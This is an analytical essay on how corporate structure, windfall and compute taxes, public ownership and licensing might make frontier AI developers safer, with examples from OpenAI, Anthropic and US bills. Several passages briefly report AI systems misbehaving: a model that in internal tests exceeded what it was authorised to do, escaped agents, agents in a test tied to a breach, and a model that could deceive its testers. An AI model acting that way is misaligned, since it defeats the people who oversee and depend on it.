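Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the site, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price, because they must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

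The main alternatives change different parts of the ordinary arrangement:

| Form | Who chooses the directors | Whose interests they weigh | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders', with wide discretion | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders', affected people's and a stated public benefit | Shareholders |
| Wider duty imposed by law | Shareholders | Those of every group the law names | Depends on the law |
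| Capped returns | No change | No change, but investors can earn only so much | No change |
| OpenAI, under its nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | On safety, only the mission | Shareholders, and attorneys general for the public |
| Anthropic, with its trust | The trust, the founders and other shareholders | As in any public benefit corporation | Shareholders |

### Public benefit status and wider duties

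Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors may pursue shareholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic decided that this status was not enough by itself because it lets directors protect the public without making them accountable to it.

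The duty to wider stakeholders that Schneier and Sanders want would apply to every corporation. In the earlier safety-spending example, a director who took it seriously would count all the damage from a catastrophe (λ = 1), even if the company would never have to pay for it. But if only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, few will bother over a danger to other people. If anyone can sue, judges will have to decide how much risk of catastrophe a new product justifies. Directors who owe something to customers, workers, neighbours and investors can also usually defend a decision by pointing to one group it helped.

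In the 2026 law review article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss doubts that a special legal form makes much difference. Directors of ordinary corporations can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Shareholders can agree in advance not to sue, and investors in Silicon Valley seldom sue anyway because it would hurt their reputations. An ordinary corporation can also guard against greedy directors by giving safety-minded shareholders a veto.

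Weiss is probably right about everyday decisions, but his argument fits Twitter's sale less well, because directors can't easily claim that refusing a high cash offer will benefit shareholders who want to accept it. Public benefit status may therefore matter most when someone tries to buy the company.

### Why capped returns can backfire

OpenAI once limited how much its investors and employees could earn from their stakes, and the excess was to go to its nonprofit parent. In theory, an investor who has reached the cap has no financial reason to push for a dangerous product. OpenAI dropped these caps when it restructured in 2025.

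Weiss sees two problems. The first is that investors may have other ways to profit. A technology company that invests in an AI developer may care less about the value of its shares than about getting early access to the developer's models or selling the developer services. Anthropic's recent share sale included a $26bn private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six make chips or rent out computing power, so they could benefit from a boom in AI even if Anthropic capped the returns on their shares in it.

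A cap also creates a problem by changing investors' appetite for risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor's stake will be worth $10bn if the company releases a model now. If the company spends another year on safety, the stake is equally likely to be worth $30bn, because customers trust the product, or $4bn, because rivals have taken the market. Waiting is worth $17bn on average, so the investor wants to wait. A $10bn cap reduces the good outcome to $10bn and the average to $7bn, so the investor wants to release the model now.

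A profit cap can favour safety if releasing a system early is a bigger gamble than waiting, because the cap removes the large gain that made early release attractive. But the financial caution that a cap encourages in investors doesn't always lead to more care with AI. A cap also doesn't increase the share of any damage that the developer expects to pay for.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit lost and kept control

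OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with $1bn in pledged donations. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise the large sums it needed for more capable systems, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's restructuring effort to this episode.

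Some AI companies give power to "alignment stewards", outsiders with no financial stake who are supposed to protect the public. But investors, business partners and founders may control the money, computing power or knowledge that the company needs. Weiss calls this informal control. Even stewards who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's directors, for example, had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the company's employees stay.

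OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, signed a public letter asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block it. After pressure from both officials, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation. They let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025, on conditions set out in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in an agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI:

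- Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
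- Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its own power to appoint directors.

The mission-only rule goes further than ordinary public benefit status, which lets directors balance safety against profit. The attorneys general can also enforce the conditions from outside the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, described the mission-only rule and the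 committee's powers as silver linings.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The conditions only partly address this concern. They require just two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company may also sit on its board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer helps provide it. The nonprofit's board may also choose to give up its controlling shares. California's attorney general would get notice and could sue, but the agreement gives the office no automatic veto.

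The committee's powers are clearest when a model is about to be released to customers. It also oversees development and can require safeguards there, but the agreement does not expressly give it the power to stop a training run. That leaves some doubt about its power to deal with dangers that appear before release, as in July's Hugging Face breach.

The mission-only rule also leaves the pressure to race in place. A director may believe that humanity will be worse off if a less careful company builds the most powerful AI first, and so may vote to release a risky model without thinking about money.

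A share offering would put more strain on the arrangement. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed confidential plans in June for an offering but had not settled its timing. Altman has since suggested that it probably won't happen before 2027. A listing would not automatically give new shareholders control, because the company generally needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue shares that carry a vote on directors. But SmartAsset cites a forecast that OpenAI will spend nearly $280bn more than it brings in between 2026 and 2030. Whoever supplies that money will have some informal control, even without a vote.

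### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a nonprofit. Its founders instead created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic justifies the trust with an argument familiar to critics of profit. It says that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its actions affect them, but the general public can't, and that AI may create larger externalities than any earlier technology. The company wants the trustees to make sure its leaders check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting the race to market above everything else. It doesn't expect them to interfere with ordinary business.

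Anthropic's trust was supposed to elect four of the board's seven directors, but on 7 October 2026 only three of those four were in place. The fourth had resigned in May and had not been replaced, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). With three directors on each side, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's directors could therefore lose a vote that their full majority would have won, although nothing suggests that the board split this way.

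Anthropic changed the arrangement when it sold shares to the public in November. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, but according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects only three by itself, and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the AP expected the founders to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

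Anthropic's seven founders also received 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so public shareholders can't outvote them. This protects Anthropic from investors who might object to spending on safety, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to hold the founders accountable. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to work through the board, where the founders may be able to deny it a majority.

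Neither the founders' power nor the trust's is necessarily permanent. If fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their special share for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic also designed the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, though the required majority rises as the trust gains power.

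Anthropic's bills also limit the choices of anyone who runs it. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, almost all for computing power and other infrastructure. It owes $69.8bn of this within 12 months, about twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Electing different directors wouldn't cancel these contracts. Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised much more, so it could survive a short pause, but a long one would be harder to afford.

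Even stewards with power may not know how to use it. Weiss distinguishes conflict problems, where managers neglect safety because they care more about something else, from competence problems, where they try to find a danger and fail. A trustee with no shares has less of a conflict than a founder, but may understand the technology less well. In November the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they must rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

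These two problems closely match the two diagnoses. Corporate form is mainly a remedy for conflicts of interest. It can also bring more experts onto a board, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. But if the technical diagnosis is right, no expert can yet verify what a very capable system will do.

Weiss also warns that unusual structures may deter investors and talented staff, and so slow useful AI development. That may be true of a typical startup, but Weiss acknowledges that frontier developers are not typical. Anthropic had just raised $81.3bn from the largest share offering on record. If development did slow, MIRI would welcome it.

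### What the companies did under pressure

Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the AP that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit is costly. Anthropic and OpenAI have each faced such a test in 2026.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that promise from its safety policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company was already a public benefit corporation with a trust, and neither prevented the change.

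Profit could explain Anthropic's decision, because a company that pauses without a lead may lose customers to its rivals. Race pressure explains it equally well. The trustees may even have agreed with it, since their duty is to humanity and they could have thought a careful company should stay near the front. The technical problem mattered too, since Anthropic could have kept its promise if safeguards had been quick and cheap.

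On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems were safe. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He made no exception for competitors in that statement, but he still has to decide how much confidence is enough. Anthropic had also warned investors that its public mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which should make it harder for them to complain if it does.

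OpenAI made a more cautious decision in September, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up the revenue the release would have brought in, while it was already spending far more than it earned.

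This counts against the simplest version of the view that blames profit, in which companies release whatever they can sell. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's nonprofit was why the company held the model back. An ordinary company might also have held back a model that could exceed its instructions while working for customers, especially after a public scandal about escaped agents. Releasing it could have hurt OpenAI more than waiting.

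OpenAI also had a specific reason to stop, because its testers had seen the model misbehave, whereas Anthropic was deciding what it would do about future models whose dangers it might not be able to measure. A company can respond to a clear warning even if it is motivated by profit, and can carry on without one even if it has a public mission. MIRI describes a harder case, in which a dangerous model behaves well throughout testing, and neither company's decision is much evidence of how its board would handle that.

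### Developers without shareholders

Some AI developers have no shareholders to satisfy. Swiss research funding agencies, universities and supercomputing centres built the Apertus model together as a public good. Schneier and Sanders say that its developers trained it only on data they had confirmed they could use for AI, using existing public computing infrastructure and renewable hydropower. Instead of building a model, governments could take board seats at existing companies by owning their shares.

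Removing profit changed a good deal about this project. It addressed complaints about copying publishers' work and about AI's environmental impact without waiting for new laws. But its developers still trained a neural network and had no special method for verifying the network's aims. Anyone can download the finished model, so the developers can't withdraw it if someone later discovers a dangerous use. Nielsen's worry about open models applies whether or not the developer wants to make money.

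Apertus is much smaller and less capable than the leading commercial models, so the comparison is limited. Its developers have not had to decide whether to stop work on a system that might be catastrophically dangerous. They also have not had to raise the money for a frontier model, the problem that led OpenAI to add a for-profit subsidiary.

A public frontier laboratory would still need to know when to stop, and OpenAI's safety committee has the same need. The committee can already halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit, and it may not count lost profits as a reason against halting. To use that power well, it needs evidence beyond those thresholds that the model is dangerous. Changes to corporate form can free a board to act on such evidence but don't produce it.

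## Windfall taxes and public ownership

A government can take a share of a company's profits, or of the company itself, instead of changing who sits on its board. Supporters of these measures may have any of three aims, which are easy to confuse. They may want to share the gains from AI, so that people who lose their jobs to it get something back. They may want to slow development by making it more expensive. Or they may want to change what companies decide, such as whether to release a model that has failed a test. A tax can fully achieve the first aim without slowing development or changing companies' decisions.

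### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing the gains is a promise and not a tax. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers commit in advance to giving away part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. The money would go towards benefiting humanity broadly, and especially towards repairing harm done by the AI that earned it. How much a company owes depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

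| Profit as a share of world product | Portion of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a $5tn profit in 2060, when world product is $268tn. It owes nothing on the first $268bn, 1% ($24.12bn) on the next $2,412bn, which takes it up to 1% of world product, and 20% ($464bn) on the remaining $2,320bn. The total is $488.12bn, a little under a tenth of its profit.

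A company might sign because it thinks such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise would cost a company with a 1% chance of earning them about $650m in today's terms, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in cash in 2015. A promise also needs no majority in a legislature, and the money can go abroad, unlike the revenue from most taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might still be better overall, and they worry that a company could find loopholes or refuse to pay.

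The leading independent AI developers would owe no windfall tax today. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A windfall tax raises money only after someone has built the AI that produces the profits. The money can compensate people for what has already happened, but it comes too late to fund research that would have made the system safe.

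### Why a tax on profit can leave care unchanged

The developer in the earlier safety-spending example spends s billion dollars on safety and expects to pay a share λ of the $1,000bn damage from a catastrophe. If its project brings in G billion dollars, its expected profit is

P(s) = G − s − 1,000λ(f + 0.09e^(−s)).

Suppose the government takes a fraction t of this profit after all costs, and bears the same fraction of any loss. The developer is left with (1 − t)P(s). An extra dollar of safety then pays for itself when

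(1 − t)(90λe^(−s) − 1) = 0.

The factor (1 − t) cancels, so the developer chooses safety spending of s = ln(90λ) at any tax rate below 100%. If it expects to pay 5% of the damage, it spends $1.5bn on safety whether the tax is zero, 50% or 90%. The tax doesn't change its decision to build either, because (1 − t)P is positive whenever P is. At a 50% rate, the government takes half of what the developer saves by cutting a corner, but it also bears half of the developer's loss if that goes wrong.

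The result applies to delay as well as spending. A developer that postpones a release for safety loses revenue, but the government would have taxed that revenue anyway.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center article, Gordon and Patel also write that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. That appeals to a government that wants to raise money without reducing AI development, but for someone who believes the frontier developers should stop, the tax does not address the problem.

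### When a profit tax does change behaviour

The result holds only if the developer can deduct every cost. If it can't deduct safety spending, each dollar of safety costs it a full dollar, but each dollar of damages it avoids saves it only (1 − t) dollars after tax. Its best level of safety spending becomes s = ln(90λ(1 − t)). With a 50% tax, the developer that pays 5% of the damage cuts its safety spending from $1.5bn to $0.8bn. If the residual risk f is 1%, the chance of catastrophe rises from 3% to 5%.

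The opposite happens if the developer can deduct safety spending but not damages. It then spends $2.2bn on safety, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%. Deduction rules get little attention in debates about taxing AI, but they can determine whether a profit tax makes AI safer or more dangerous. The Windfall Clause should be fairly close to neutral on ordinary expenses, because a longer report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defines profit as income before income taxes.

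Investors may also anticipate the tax. Suppose a project costs $10bn and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $150bn. It is worth $5bn on average, so investors fund it. If the government then announces a 50% tax on the profits of successful projects, with no refund for failures, success leaves investors with $70bn instead of $140bn. Failure still costs them $10bn, so the project loses $2bn on average. If the government refunded half of each failed investment, the project would be worth $2.5bn and investors would fund it. A windfall tax without refunds therefore discourages long shots, and frontier AI developers are among the biggest long shots in the economy. The tax would slow AI development, which few supporters of windfall taxes say they want.

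A tax could also make winning a race less attractive. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races. Enmity e is again how bad a team considers a rival's success, with a disaster counting as 1. Let t be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how little the teams care about the causes that receive it. At d = 0 they value the donation as much as their own profit, and at d = 1 it is worth nothing to them. The teams then behave as if their enmity were

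e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

For two teams that know each other's capability, with e = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster without the clause is 23%. If the winner gives away half, the chance falls to 12% when d = 0 and to 15% when d = 0.4, but stays at 23% when d = 1. The last case is the neutrality result again. The clause halves both the prize for winning and what the winner would lose in a disaster, so the teams are no more careful than before.

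The formula is probably too pessimistic about companies that don't care where the money goes. It assumes that a tax shrinks everything a losing team still enjoys along with the winner's profit. But if the race ends well, the losers are also alive, and a tax doesn't change what that is worth to them. Suppose a team values being alive as much as the whole prize. Winning is then worth 2, losing 1 and disaster 0, so enmity is 0.5. A 50% tax reduces winning to 1.5 and leaves losing at 1, so enmity falls to 0.33 and the chance of disaster to 16%. Nobody knows how real executives weigh these things, and some may want to be first more than they want the money.

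Bova and colleagues also find that companies often have good reason to sign. In their standard case, with the same e and number of teams, a promise to give away the entire prize leaves every company better off if d is no more than about 0.4, because it removes the danger in the race. But they assume that the promise takes effect only once every competitor has joined. A national tax takes effect without foreign companies and leaves their prize unchanged. Like the original model, this version leaves out residual risk.

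### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would give the federal government half of every company with more than $200m a year in AI sales.

Companies would pay this tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The Treasury would get half of every class of shares, regardless of the company's charter. On a plain reading, that includes the special shares through which Anthropic's founders and its trust choose directors, so the bill would dilute the trust's power, which is an existing safeguard, as well as the founders'.

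Companies would also have to separate AI from their other businesses within 90 days. An AI company could not own, lend to, or share directors with a non-AI business. Google, for example, would have to split its AI operations from search advertising.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing. The press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the first payment at more than $1,000 a person. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He acknowledged that many of the companies don't make a profit. Five per cent of $7tn is $350bn, and since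 the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700bn a year in dividends to cover it.

The initial levy works much like the neutral tax described above. Private shareholders keep half of the company's gains and bear half of its losses, so the most profitable amount of safety work stays the same.

New investment is different, because whenever a company issued more shares it would have to give the Treasury an equal number for free. Suppose private shareholders and the fund each own $100bn of a company, which sells $10bn of new shares to build a data centre that adds $15bn to its value. The company is now worth $215bn, and private shareholders own half, or $107.5bn. The new investors own $10bn of that, leaving the original shareholders with $97.5bn, a loss of $2.5bn on a profitable project. If the company had borrowed the $10bn instead, they would have gained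 $2.5bn.

AI companies would therefore borrow more and sell fewer shares. Developers that lose money every year may not be able to borrow enough, so the bill could slow them down. But a developer that builds less has no new reason to be careful about what it builds. Any added care would have to come from the government's votes.

### What the commission could do with its votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would control the fund's shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes one seat as representing "AI safety expertise". Under the bill itself, experience in developing, deploying or governing AI would qualify someone for that seat,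 so a product manager who left OpenAI more than two years ago could fill it.

The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its shares could elect. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even if it hurt the company's finances, and shareholders could not sue them for it. These duties and protections go well beyond public benefit status. In the safety-spending example, a government director could count all the damage from a catastrophe, not just the company's share.

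However, the bill does not rank the five goals, so a commissioner chosen to represent labour may use the fund's influence to prevent layoffs, the example Sanders gave when he presented the bill. With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority, such as a merger, but could not pass one on its own. A training run is harder to stop, because managers can usually start one without asking the board or the shareholders.

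The clause that matters more for race pressure forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. An owner with half of every frontier developer could in principle end the race between them by voting for all of them to slow down together. Under this clause, the commission might be able to ask each company to meet the same testing standard, but it probably could not delay two rivals' models until both were safe.

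American Action Forum, objecting from the other side, doubts that anyone could enforce the clause, because government directors with the same goals will tend to vote the same way at every company. It sees this as a threat to competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, a shared owner is one of the things that make a race safer, so someone who blames the technology might hope that the directors do vote the same way.

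### Whether a public owner would say no

A government that owns half the industry gains when the industry grows. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a government can't neutrally regulate a company it partly owns. The government already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and it can prosecute or subsidise them. If the commission blocked a release and the companies lost half their value, a $1,000 payment would eventually fall to $500, and voters would notice.

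Sanders replies that owning shares gives the public a say. He told reporters that the commissioners would be accountable to the public, "which we do not have right now". He wanted people to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, and he thought this went further than Sam Altman's proposal. Sanders has also proposed a ban on superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't expect shareholder votes to deal with every danger.

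The earlier figures support his reply up to a point. If a project brings in $50bn and spends $4.5bn on safety, the public's half of the remainder is about $23bn. The public also bears most of the expected damage, which is $11bn if the residual risk is 1% and $101bn if it is 10%. A public owner who counted both the income and the damage would approve the project at 1% risk and refuse it at 10%. A private owner who expected to pay 5% of the damage would build at either level of risk.

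Owning half the industry does not necessarily make a government reckless, because it would lose more than it would gain from a catastrophe. But officials see the payments every year, while the danger is an estimate that they may prefer to believe is low. If the danger comes from the technology itself, no one can measure the remaining risk well enough to prove them wrong. A regulator with no shares has the same difficulty measuring the risk, but it receives no payments that depend on the answer.

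Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (the payment would actually be yearly) raises the reverse objection that if the commission did vote against the companies' financial interests, the companies would earn less and the fund would fail. This is a fair criticism of the $7tn estimate, which uses share prices from before any such law. It is a weaker criticism of the commission's votes, since a veto would hardly be needed if it never reduced the companies' profits.

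A small government stake without voting rights could be worse for safety than either full public control or no stake at all. OpenAI has floated a 5% government stake, and The Next Web (2026) reported in July that its voting rights were among several unsettled questions. Such a stake would share some of the gains, but it would also give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, perhaps without any power over how the company grows. President Trump has also talked of making the public "a partner" in AI companies, but he was describing a share of the money.

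### Taxes on compute, tokens and data centres

A tax on compute affects activity more directly than a tax on profit, because the developer pays it on every unit it uses, whether or not it makes money. If each doubling of the compute in a training run adds the same amount to a developer's expected revenue, the amount of compute that maximizes expected profit is inversely proportional to its price. A 25% tax would then make the run a fifth smaller.

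Some advocates of a compute tax hope it will both slow AI's rise and replace the tax revenue that will disappear if wages shrink, according to ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), a think tank's case against the idea. Gordon and Patel point out that these goals conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax. They add that a compute tax raises less as training becomes more efficient. Greater efficiency would also weaken the tax's effect on safety, since a developer could reach the same dangerous capability while paying less tax.

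Ordinary tax advice also weighs against taxing compute. In *Future tax policy*, an article based on a working paper with Lee Lockwood, Korinek recommends taxing the AI services used by final consumers rather than investments in productive capital. That makes sense for a government that wants growth and revenue. But large training runs, the activity that worries MIRI most, are investments in productive capital, so they would go untaxed.

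A token tax follows this advice more closely. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define a token tax as a surcharge on model use that the customer pays at the point of sale. They argue that existing tools for monitoring compute could help enforce it, and that it would raise money in the countries where people use AI instead of only where companies host it. They propose it as a remedy for economic risks such as falling wages and shrinking tax revenue, which they contrast with the capability risks that most AI safety research deals with.

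Representative Greg Casar has proposed the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and help create jobs for displaced workers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Bill Gates has suggested taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, an extract from the newspaper's DealBook. A token tax may be difficult to collect. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks how anyone would identify a single token when companies can divide and rearrange digital things endlessly.

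For catastrophic risk, the larger problem is that a tax at the point of sale doesn't cover models that companies use themselves. July's Hugging Face breach involved agents in an internal test, so a tax on token sales wouldn't have applied to them. A token tax could even encourage a developer to move computing power from serving customers to its own AI research, which would be untaxed. The tax might still slow development indirectly by reducing the revenue that attracts investors.

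Data centre taxes fall somewhere in between. In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed limiting the tax benefits for new data centres and adding an excise tax, a charge on a particular product or activity, to help the communities and workers most affected by data centres. This would make new computing capacity more expensive for everyone. Companies would pay whether they used a data centre to answer customers' questions or to train the next frontier model, so most of the slowdown might fall on uses that few people consider catastrophic.

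The 34 taxes in Ramzanali's survey also include charges on data centres' electricity and water, tariffs on AI chips, taxes on data, levies on layoffs, and higher taxes on wealth. In his summary, Ramzanali says that taxes can make companies pay their fair share, make data centres bear their local costs, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check power, but he does not list preventing a catastrophe. Brookings published another survey, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, in the same month as Ramzanali's.

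Most of these taxes are meant to distribute wealth, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving extinction risk to other laws. If Butterick is right that AI will concentrate wealth until democracy fails, then sharing the wealth is urgent even if every model works as intended. Taxes that raise money before any windfall arrives could also pay for inspectors and safety research, but Sanders, Casar and Wyden have other uses in mind.

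Two of the measures could directly lower the chance of catastrophe. Government directors could refuse dangerous projects if they had good evidence and managers needed their approval. A heavy tax on training compute could make the largest runs smaller or rarer, but each developer would still decide how much to build, and one that expects an enormous reward may pay the tax. To set the right rate, the government would need a good estimate of the residual risk.

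## Licensing and government approval before release

A licensing requirement lets a public authority decide whether an AI system can be released, while a tax leaves that decision to the developer. The law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) describes a licence as permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Registration is milder because it mainly requires a company to tell the government what it is doing.

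### How a licence works

American vaccine licensing illustrates the usual steps in licensing. The law specifies which activity needs a licence, in this case selling a vaccine. The manufacturer applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its evidence, including laboratory studies, clinical trials and details of how it makes the product. The FDA may also inspect the factory. It then decides whether the evidence meets the legal standard for a licence, which is that the vaccine is safe, pure and potent. If the FDA refuses the licence, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

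An AI licence would need a trigger, evidence and a standard for approval. The trigger might be a large training run or a plan to release a powerful model. Most of the evidence would come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The standard is harder to set because experts don't agree on what a developer would have to show.

If a developer needs a licence to train, the authority has to decide before the model exists, so it can check the developer's security and plans but can only guess what the model will be able to do. Guha and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers have argued such licences may be necessary anyway, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model, or its developer might never plan to release it widely.

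If a developer needs a licence only to release a model, the authority can test the finished model, but the developer may already be using it by then. Instead of requiring applications, a government could have the power to stop a model after release. It would then have to notice the danger in time, and it would be too late to stop an open model.

### How the Senate proposal lost its licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a new agency to license the development of advanced AI. Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023).

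In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. Companies would need a license from an independent body to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. Applicants would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and data, report harmful incidents and submit to audits. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

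Two years later, the two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but it would not require a licence. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and the fine for violations would be at least $1m a day.

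The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could then legally release the model whatever the findings, even if the model had deceived its testers. A developer that refused testing would break the law, but the fine may be too small to deter it. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365m, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

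Hawley and Blumenthal wanted Congress to see test results before deciding how to regulate. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, and would also have to develop options as drastic as nationalisation. This order is sensible if there is plenty of time, but Congress would have to pass a second act to create an actual licence.

### The American AI Security Act

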